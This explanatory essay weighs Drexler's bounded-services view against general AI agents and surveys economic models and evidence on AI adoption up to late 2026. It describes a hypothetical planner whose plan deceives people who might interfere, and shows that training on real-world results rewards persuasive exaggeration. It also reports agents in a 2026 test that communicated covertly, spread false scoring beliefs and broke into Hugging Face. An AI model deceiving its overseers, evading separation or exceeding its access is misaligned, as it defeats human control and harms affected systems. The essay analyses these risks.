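After GPT-4 appeared, Drexler acknowledged that he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services. He had also argued that a single general system would be harder to build than a set of services. He now thought language models had weakened this argument significantly, though not decisively.

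Broad models also have an economic advantage, much like the standard flip-flops in digital clocks. A language model is wasteful for many simple jobs, but its developer can train it once and sell it for thousands of uses. The developer of a separate translation model has to recover its costs from translation alone.

Specialisation has survived, but companies now achieve it by fitting a broad model to a particular role with instructions, extra training or their own records, as KPMG did with its assistant. Drexler came to think that general ability makes specialised systems easier to produce. One model could supply most of the software services in the helmet example, with each copy working on its own bounded task.

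Such an arrangement keeps tasks bounded, as in Drexler's model, but no longer limits the systems to narrow abilities. It could therefore show that an economy can do without general agents, but not that narrow AI is enough to transform it.

### When the coordinator becomes a general agent

The planning service is the part of the helmet example most likely to become a general agent. Suppose the managers told it to make the company profitable, allowed it to use any other service and let it carry out its own plans. In the discussion of Shah's summary, Dai asked why someone couldn't do this by connecting a plan maker to a plan executor and giving it internet access.

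Drexler argues that a collection of services differs from a single agent even if each service behaves like a rational agent. Services can compete with or criticise one another, and a client can consult one service about another's proposal. Their separate goals need not combine into one overall goal. Shah adds that people can read a plan before anything acts on it, and that developers have not trained the combined system to pursue a long-term goal.

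An operator can remove most of these safeguards. If the plan goes straight to the executor, nobody reads it. Dai imagined a service whose plan to cure cancer includes deceiving anyone who might interfere. The service would have completed a bounded task, but carrying out its plan could still be disastrous. Shah agreed that dangerous aims could be in the plan instead of the service, but he thought people would find them more easily there.

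Even people who read the plan may be misled, so it matters what developers train a planning service to achieve. Suppose a client has a 50 per cent chance of accepting an honest plan, which would be worth 100 to them, and a 90 per cent chance of accepting an exaggerated plan, which would be worth only 80.

| What training rewards | Honest plan | Exaggerated plan |
|---|---|---|
| Results in the world | 50 | 72 |
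| Results if the client accepts the plan | 100 | 80 |

An AI service that gives advice learns to exaggerate if developers reward it for actual results, because persuading the client to follow the advice improves its score. Drexler recommends rewarding it for the results expected if the client accepts the advice, so that it gains nothing from persuasion. He warns that competition may still favour the systems that give the most appealing advice.

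Training can also make services less separate. A commenter on Shah's summary suggested that developers could train them together, so that a translation service's errors would help improve the language service it relies on. Shah replied that the shared parts would become more integrated and harder for people to understand. Designs can fall anywhere between fully separate services and a single integrated system.

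A coordinator that can use any service, pursues a broad goal from step to step and needs no approval would be a general agent, however many programs it contains. Drexler sees no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents. The helmet company's arrangement is safer because its managers hold the long-term goal, choose among the options and can stop the work. If they hand over those roles to save time, they may create a general agent without building any new AI system.

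### The 2019 forecast in late 2026

By late 2026 the leading models are broadly capable, and people often run them as single agents or in teams. Drexler's forecast was right about only some of this.

| What Drexler expected in 2019 | The position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Specialised systems would provide specialised services | Mostly wrong: one broad model can provide many services, although specialised tools such as AlphaFold remain important |
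| Automated research would improve AI without any system having to rewrite itself | Largely right so far: AI does a growing share of AI research, and developers release the results as new models |
| Broad services would come before general agents | Right about the order: chat assistants came years before agents that could finish long jobs |
| General agents would offer no compelling value | Doubtful: demand for agents is strong, although most of them work on bounded tasks |
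| People would keep strategic decisions | Mostly right so far: a person usually sets an agent's task |

Gwern's argument has been most clearly right about demand for agents. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AI companies are trying to build agents because users want them and building them makes business sense. It also argues that training AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, whether or not developers want this. Drexler had allowed for some of this, since he thought someone would probably build general agents unless others actively prevented it.

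Many current agents resemble the system Dai described. A language model makes a plan, software carries out each step with tools such as a web browser, and the model revises the plan when something goes wrong. Developers now also train models on long tasks from start to finish, which weakens Shah's distinction between an integrated agent and a planner with an executor attached.

Teams of agents look more like Drexler's collection of services, because their members divide the work and check one another's results. But the members may all be copies of one broad model and share its blind spots, which would make their checks less independent than those of separately developed services. A team can also pursue a large goal for a long time with few human decisions.

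These developments show which path AI companies found cheapest and most profitable, but not that the service path was impossible, since nobody tried to cover the whole economy with bounded services and failed. The history of language models offers some evidence about whether that approach could have worked.

One part of that history supports Drexler. Alexander had worried that the easiest way to produce a broad reasoner might be training it in simulated worlds, where it could develop drives like those of an evolved animal. Instead, broad ability came mainly from predicting text, and the early language models answered questions without pursuing lasting goals. A system can therefore have broad ability without pursuing goals. But the same models could readily play the part of a dangerous agent, which Drexler found far from reassuring.

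The need for coordination counts against a purely narrow version of his model. In the helmet example, the conversation service has to interpret any request the managers might make, and the planning service has to take account of what every other service can do. So far only broad models have done this well. A collection of only narrow systems therefore seems less plausible than it did in 2019, unless people do the coordinating. Many companies already use broad models for bounded tasks, so a collection of those seems more plausible.

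### Leaving out agency on purpose

If markets favour agents, capable AI without agency may exist only if someone deliberately builds it. Drexler still recommends structures of AI systems with separate, visible roles, which he calls open agencies. He still sees no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent would be more valuable or safer. Open agencies can contain agents, as long as each has a limited task.

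Bengio and colleagues propose a more radical separation, a "Scientist AI" that would try to explain the world without acting in it. One part, a world model, would generate theories that could account for the available data. The other part would use those theories to answer questions, with probabilities that reflect how uncertain the theories are.

For example, suppose a company asks whether a new chemical process is likely to cause an accident. One theory has a 70 per cent chance of being true and puts the risk at 1 per cent. A rival theory has a 30 per cent chance of being true and puts the risk at 20 per cent. The combined estimate is

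0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 20% = 6.7%

A system that relied only on the more likely theory would report a risk of 1 per cent and miss most of the danger. Scientist AI is meant to avoid this overconfidence by including every plausible theory in the calculation.

The proposal differs from Drexler's in that a single system could have very broad knowledge. If the design works, the system would be safe because it would have no goals in the world and no means of pursuing any. Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to develop the idea.

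Scientist AI would still face the pressures that Gwern describes. Researchers could ask it which experiment would be most informative, but they would have to run the experiment themselves, and rivals with agents might work faster. An operator could also turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would most likely achieve a goal and sending the answers to software that carries them out. Even a perfectly non-agentic system would therefore need rules about what people may connect to it.

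Bengio and colleagues suggest two main uses for Scientist AI. As a research assistant, it could speed up discovery while people chose the goals and did the experiments, which could transform the economy without general agents. As a guardrail, it would estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if the risk was too high. This would make agents safer to use, but they would still be doing the work.

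## Where AI differs from earlier machines

AI agents can already plan a job, divide it among copies of the same model and change the plan when a step fails. No steam engine, electric motor or spreadsheet could do any of this, so the precedents may be a poor guide to AI. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, distinguishes two ways AI could matter. As a general-purpose technology, it would change economies, armies and politics broadly but gradually, and some fields long before others. If it took over human labour in most domains, it would be a revolutionary technology, and the closest comparisons would be the start of farming and the industrial revolution.

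Because Garfinkel's distinction depends on how much human work AI replaces, many narrow systems together could in principle be revolutionary. Whether they are revolutionary depends on who reorganises work around them, how completely they replace people and how fast they spread. On each point, some researchers expect AI to differ from earlier machines.

### AI that organises the work

American manufacturers needed decades to reorganise their factories around electric motors. AI that could do the reorganising might remove much of that delay. AI agents could also form organisations of their own, whereas every earlier machine had to work inside an organisation of people.

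In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) revisit the economist Ronald Coase's question of why one giant firm doesn't employ everyone. They answer that people in large firms spend more time in meetings, lose information when they hand work over, and drift towards their own goals. In their model, developed at Google DeepMind, every worker, human or AI, has two kinds of ability. Competence is skill at particular tasks, such as coding or writing, and coordination is the ability to work well with others.

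In their illustrative example, a firm with *m* workers produces

output per worker = competence × e^(1.75*m*/(1+*m*)) × (1+*m*)^(*c*−1)

where *c* is the workers' average coordination. The middle term is the gain from dividing work more finely, which levels off as the firm grows. The last term is the net effect of having more colleagues. If *c* is below 1, each extra colleague eventually costs more than the finer division of work is worth, and output per worker peaks at a size of 1.75/(1−*c*) − 1. If *c* is above 1, a larger firm always produces more per worker.

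| Average coordination | Best size of firm | Output per worker at that size, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (most people in the example) | 6 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 16–17 | 1.4 |
| 0.95 | 34 | 1.7 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 2.0 |
| Above 1 | No limit | Keeps rising as the firm grows |

Doubling competence would double output per worker in every row but leave the best size unchanged, which is why Imas and colleagues treat competence and coordination as separate thresholds.

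Competence in the example depends heavily on a firm's weakest skill. A coder who scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing has a competence of only 1.8, and raising the coding score to 90 would lift it to about 2. But if the firm hires equal numbers of these coders and of writers with the reverse scores, it averages 5 in each skill and its competence is 5. A narrow system can therefore excel at one task and still achieve little until it works with people or machines that have the missing skills.

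The example has fourteen people: six coders, six writers and two coordinators, who code and write poorly but make teams work better. Firms can also run as many copies of an AI agent as they want, at a cost of 1 each. The firms sell in two markets, one practically unlimited and one small.

| The AI agent | Firms made up only of AI | People |
|---|---|---|
| About average for a person at tasks and coordination | About seven copies each | All keep their jobs, but specialists' pay falls from 4.15 to 2.90 |
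| Better than anyone at tasks, average at coordination | Still about seven copies each | Coordinators now earn more than specialists, 0.48 against 0.39 |
| Above 1 in coordination, but not better than the best people at tasks | One giant firm supplies the large market | Specialists work in the small market, and some coordinators lose their jobs |
| Better than anyone at both, and above 1 in coordination | One giant firm supplies the large market | Specialists still work in the small market, and coordinators lose their jobs |

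Pay falls even in the first row because AI, unlike a skilled person, can be copied, which makes skill less scarce. A giant AI firm would be a change that steam engines and computers could not have caused.

It is less clear how much more the economy would produce. With coordination at 1.04, a firm of a million AI agents would produce only about a third more per agent than a firm of a thousand. On these numbers, crossing the threshold has a larger effect on who produces the output than on the amount. Imas and colleagues call the formula "a little 'ad hoc'" and do not offer their scenarios as forecasts.

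Abrupt job losses can also come well before the threshold. In another version of the example, people can earn as much outside these firms as an AI copy costs to run. AI-only firms then become cheaper than human ones when the AI's coordination reaches about 0.85, and all twelve specialists lose their jobs at once.

Current agents seem to coordinate poorly. Imas and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which teams of language models failed on 41 to 87 per cent of tasks because they worked at cross purposes, lost information in handovers or checked results badly. Another study found that adding agents worsened performance on step-by-step planning by 39 to 70 per cent. Those agents were much weaker than today's, but in September 2026 the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown still attributed less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents, and the rest to what single agents could do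 over long periods.

During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately found a way to communicate. They exchanged 70,000 messages, and about 700 of the agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Imas and colleagues treat this as a breakdown, since the agents spread false beliefs about how the test would score them and neglected their assigned work. But the agents also organised themselves on a large scale without being asked.

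Even excellent coordination would not guarantee fast adaptation, because a large team of agents could efficiently divide up work on the wrong plan. S. B. Paine saw that the owners of the Columbia mill should rethink how they used power inside the building, which took a different skill from sharing information without losing any. The model also compares economies only before and after AI improves, leaving out the years in between.

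AI can also help people coordinate, which requires much less capability. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (Farach, 2026) starts from evidence that firms are removing layers of management as they adopt AI, and builds a model in which AI changes how firms are organised as well as who does which task. Narrow AI could change firms' organisation by summarising reports or tracking who is waiting for what.

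New firms may offer the quickest route, because they have no old routines to replace. American factories of the 1920s gained most from electricity for a similar reason. Esposito and Zhang cite two studies finding that generative AI has raised the number of new firms by between 10 and 20 per cent in the industries where it helps founders most. But new firms take time to grow. In the computing era, American firms that first hired staff in 1978 or later had 42 per cent of all payroll jobs by 1998.

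### Workers that can be manufactured

Before about 1900, higher economic output could support more people, who then raised output further through their work and ideas. Then birth rates fell as countries grew richer, and extra output no longer led to extra workers. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that AI could restore this feedback loop if it fully replaced human labour, because companies could then build workers as they build machines.

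The new loop could run much faster than the old one. In the growth models that Erdil and Besiroglu favour, an economy cannot grow much faster in the long run than its workforce can. Human populations can grow by at most about 3 per cent a year, whereas an AI workforce can grow as fast as companies can build chips and power stations.

Their simplest model does not need any improvement in technology:

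*Y* = *A* *L*^0.7 *K*^0.3

Here *L* counts human and AI workers together, and *K* is all other capital. The economy invests a share *s* of its output in AI workers, which cost *p* dollars each, and in other capital. Growth exceeds 30 per cent a year if

*p* ≤ 150,000 × *s*^(10/7)

To estimate *p*, Erdil and Besiroglu assumed that an AI worker needs as much computing as a human brain, roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 2023 prices, that much computing cost about 15,000 dollars. The economy would then have to invest about 20 per cent of its output, which is normal for Western countries and lower than in much of East Asia.

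The result is sensitive to the cost of an AI worker. With the same investment rate, growth would be about 18 per cent a year at 30,000 dollars per worker and 6 per cent at 150,000. The formula also ignores wear and obsolescence, which Erdil and Besiroglu assume take far less than 30 per cent off the value of equipment each year. If all the equipment lost a tenth of its value each year, growth of 30 per cent would fall to about 20.

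The model also extrapolates far beyond today's ratio of equipment to workers. Growth is fastest when 70 per cent of investment goes to AI workers and 30 per cent to other capital, which leaves each 15,000-dollar AI worker with only about 6,400 dollars of other capital. The average American worker has about 424,000 dollars' worth, according to Erdil and Besiroglu's figures. An AI that writes software may need little besides its own chips, but one that builds houses or makes steel would need far more equipment.

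Growth is faster still if AI workers also do research. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate that a 1 per cent increase in research effort eventually raises productivity by about 0.32 per cent. If an economy doubled its machines, AI workers and research effort, output would eventually rise 2.5-fold rather than just double, because technology would also improve. Growth would then keep accelerating, as in the earlier model of fully automated research.

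Restrepo (2025) reaches a related result by dividing work into bottleneck work, which is essential for unhindered growth, and supplementary work, which is not. If computers can do all valuable work, the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work, and growth then depends on how fast computing power expands. People may keep some supplementary work, but their wages approach the cost of the computing power that could replace them, and labour's share of national income approaches zero.

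This result does not carry over to narrow AI because people must still do some of the tasks that limit output. In the earlier example of partial automation with an elasticity of 0.5, perfect and free machines that did half of all tasks raised output fourfold. A thousand times as many machines would add nothing more, because the same number of people would still be doing the other half. Automating more tasks would raise this limit on output, but it would remain until every task was automated.

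The ceiling can be very high, though. Machines that did 90 per cent of tasks would allow output to rise a hundredfold, enough for about eighteen years of growth at 30 per cent. At 99 per cent, the limit would be ten thousandfold, or 35 years of such growth. Almost complete automation could therefore look like full automation for a generation. But to do 99 per cent of tasks, a collection of systems would have to do most physical work and most of the coordinating and adapting. The collection as a whole would hardly be narrow, even if each system in it were.

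When AI does only desk work, the remaining physical work limits the gains. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026) describes estimates by Ben Jones and co-authors of the effect of AI doing all research work that needs no physical activity. Output could rise as much as 15-fold in computer science and statistics, but only three- or fourfold in chemistry and biology, which depend on experiments.

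An economy might also start with narrow AI and move gradually towards full replacement. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which growing stocks of data allow machines to take over more tasks, while growing stocks of capital supply the machines. Either process alone produces only limited growth, but together they produce runaway growth, even if machines and people are poor substitutes at any given moment, because the set of tasks that need people keeps shrinking. The model gets this result by assuming that every bottleneck can eventually be automated.

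Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds that widespread automation, followed by explosive growth, will occur by 2100. They warn against confidence in either direction because the forecast applies growth models to conditions no economy has experienced.

### Whether AI spreads faster

AI runs on computers and networks that most offices already have, whereas factories needed power stations, wires and motors before they could use electricity. Andrew McAfee, who studies how technology affects business, expects generative AI to have an impact sooner than steam or electricity did, because it spreads over the internet and people can use it in ordinary language.

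In *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, where "GPT" means general-purpose technology, the economist Robin Hanson quotes McAfee and disagrees with him. He argues that firms need much more than access and an easy interface to get value from AI, and that many have found this hard. Enthusiasts made similar claims about the internet in the late 1990s. It did eventually have big effects, but they took far longer than the enthusiasts had said. Hanson expects AI to need decades too.

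Hanson's doubts are about speed. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a 2001 model in which Hanson found that growth could jump from 4.3 per cent a year to around 40 per cent once machines did most jobs. His doubts are compatible with that model if today's AI is still far from doing most jobs.

Esposito and Zhang compare the timelines of different technologies. The table combines their dates with the start dates of the productivity surges described by David and Wright and by Brynjolfsson and colleagues.

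| | Electricity | Personal computers | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | 1879–82: Edison's lamp and power station | 1971: microprocessor | 2012: AlexNet, an image-recognition system |
| First usable product | 1896: Niagara transmission line | 1977: first mass-market models | 2019: GPT-2, a language model |
| Years from breakthrough to product | 14 | 6 | 6 |
| Use seven or eight years after the product | A tenth of factory power | 25% of workers | 45% of workers |
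| Start of the productivity surge | 1919 (manufacturing), 23 years after the product | 1995, 18 years after the product | None so far |

AI has reached workers faster than the personal computer, which took sixteen years to reach a similar share of them. But the internet spread about as fast as AI, with 42 per cent of workers using it in 2001, six years after it opened to business. Since AI relies on the internet, slower adoption would have been surprising.

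The comparison depends on the starting date chosen for AI. Hardly anyone used GPT-2 at work, and if ChatGPT, released in November 2022, counts as the first usable product, AI took less than four years to reach 45 per cent of workers. The last row matters more for growth, but AI has no figure there yet. If AI's productivity surge came 18 years after GPT-2, the same wait as for the personal computer, it would begin in about 2037.

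The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain why fast adoption might not shorten that wait. Work on AI passes through four stages: new methods, useful products, early adoption by individuals, and adaptation by organisations and institutions. Narayanan assigns each stage its own speed limits in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a talk. For example, a product may be too unreliable, users may need time to learn it, or a law may have to change.

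User counts mostly measure early adoption. According to Narayanan's slides, when 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours involved it. If AI made those hours a quarter more productive, economy-wide labour productivity would rise by about 0.1 to 0.9 per cent.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that better AI will not remove the later obstacles, because many of them lie outside the AI system. For instance, American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not modernising it. They expect the effects of AI to be profound but gradual, even if its abilities keep improving rapidly.

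One of their examples shows that product design can sometimes remove an obstacle quickly. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reasoned at length before answering, hardly any ChatGPT users had tried them. Use rose sharply once ChatGPT began choosing the model automatically. Better AI may also remove obstacles of this kind, but it cannot pass a law or make two rival departments merge. It could draft the law or plan the merger, but that would save time only if drafting or planning was the slow part.

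Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, identifies a delay that earlier computers mostly did not cause, which is that an expert has to check AI's output wherever someone is accountable for the result. Frey calls the time this takes a "verification tax". A spreadsheet may contain the wrong numbers, but nobody has to check whether it added them up correctly. AI, however, can produce a convincing court filing with invented citations, as a leading New York law firm found in 2026.

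AI's effect on productivity varies with the work. Frey cites a study in which an AI assistant made customer-support staff about 14 per cent more productive, because their tasks were standardised and the answers easy to judge. In a trial with experienced programmers working on their own projects, AI tools made them about 19 per cent slower, largely because they spent time on instructions, waiting and corrections. That trial used tools from early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current agents.

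Machines can also do some of the checking. EconoTimes describes projects in which the business professor Ethan Mollick used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with AI critics, fact-checkers and judges. These reviewers found errors and proposed corrections, but Mollick still had to notice when the work as a whole was too long, repetitive or dull. If this is typical, automation will most reduce the checking people have to do where mistakes are easy to define.

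Frey also warns that firms using AI to write first drafts may hire and train fewer junior lawyers and analysts, and later lack experts who can check the drafts.

### Adoption and productivity so far

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the U.S. Federal Reserve find that use of AI is growing rapidly but that most firms use it lightly or not at all. AI's effects on total productivity and employment appear small so far. American productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but mostly for reasons that predate generative AI. The researchers still think large and lasting effects on productivity are likely.

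AI's clearest effects so far come from the money that companies spend on it. Carollo and colleagues find that building data centres has raised the prices of memory chips and other components enough to push up inflation. According to EconoTimes, the economist Jason Furman thinks that the AI building boom and rising stock prices have clearly supported demand. He also sees early signs that AI has slightly increased what the economy can produce, though he considers the evidence debatable. Spending on a machine adds to demand whether or not the machine raises productivity, as when a factory owner bought a dynamo in 1900.

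Frey's productivity figures support the same conclusion. Output per hour grew at an annual rate of 1.8 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, but a measure that excludes the effect of running people and machines harder grew by only 0.2 per cent over the year. The two figures cover different lengths of time, so they do not show exactly how much of the growth was temporary.

Payroll records also show no clear effect. Esposito and Zhang find that, up to early 2026, industries where language models could affect more of the work did not lose more jobs at existing workplaces or add more at new ones. In their model, a sudden 50 per cent improvement in AI's efficiency would have cut paid hours by 4.6 per cent, which the data rule out. If the same improvement spread over seven years, hours would fall by at most 0.23 per cent, which is too little to detect, so the records fit either a gradual effect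 or none.

Gains at one step can fail to reach the finished product, as in software development. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used 300 million records of coding, task tracking and meetings at 718 firms to compare those that adopted AI at different times. Both coding assistants and agents made programmers more productive, but output rose by less. With agents, the bottleneck was code review, in which colleagues check a change before accepting it. Reviews took longer, contained more comments and led to more revisions, much as one would expect from Frey's argument.

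Faster coding would have a limited effect even if reviews took no longer. Suppose coding takes a third of the time spent on a program and AI makes coding three times as fast. By Amdahl's law, the whole job speeds up by only about 29 per cent.

### What people want from cheaper output

Even if firms removed every bottleneck in production, the extra output would be worth little unless people wanted it. The economist Diane Coyle makes this point in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026). Most economic studies of AI examine how much more people could produce, and few examine what the extra output would be for.

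Coyle argues that growth comes from solving problems that people still have. In the mid-fifteenth century, European scribes copied perhaps 50,000 manuscripts a year. Within fifty years of Gutenberg's first press, printers were producing millions of books, and printing went on to change religion, science and education. Yet printing makes up only about 0.5 per cent of the British economy today, and electricity generation about 2 per cent.

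Lighting is an example. In the middle of the nineteenth century, people had to work about three hours to buy an hour of good reading light. By the late twentieth century they had to work less than half a second, a more than 20,000-fold drop. People use far more light than they did, but the increase is much smaller than the fall in price. They now spend so little of their income on light that making it even cheaper would add almost nothing to growth.

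A technology that makes up a small share of GDP today may still have contributed a lot in the past. Light became cheap through a long series of improvements, each of which made people better off. Coyle's examples are therefore consistent with large gains from AI that eventually run out in each use, which is again Baumol's effect. They are strongest as evidence against forecasts of decades of explosive growth, which would require people to keep finding new things they want machines to produce.

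Coyle expects value to move towards trust, human relationships and handmade goods. These would remain a bottleneck on growth even if AI could do everything else, as would the relational goods that Moll and Imas mention.

### Capable agents in an unchanged economy

By late 2026, agents could finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, but their effect on national productivity was still hard to detect. Solow made a similar observation about computers in 1987, before most of their gains had arrived. A small effect today is therefore weak evidence about how large the effect will eventually be.

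Agents with broad abilities have met many of the same obstacles as electric motors, which is evidence against the idea that ability alone transforms an economy. Most firms use agents lightly, people still approve the results, and speeding up one step often just lengthens the queue at the next. Some gains may also be missing from the statistics because firms are still investing in new ways of working, as the productivity J-curve predicts.

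Economically, today's agents resemble the earlier machines more than their abilities suggest, because they mostly work inside organisations that people designed. Their record so far is better evidence about AI that relies on people to adapt than about AI that could do the adapting itself. Better coordination between agents could change this quickly. Imas expects the first signs to appear in wages, before employment or firm size changes much, and wants researchers to measure how well agents work together, which most tests leave out.

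Another test is how soon firms get the full benefit. With computers, the gains peaked about seven years after adoption. If AI agents can do much of the work of changing business processes, firms that adopted them in 2026 should reach their full gains well before 2033.
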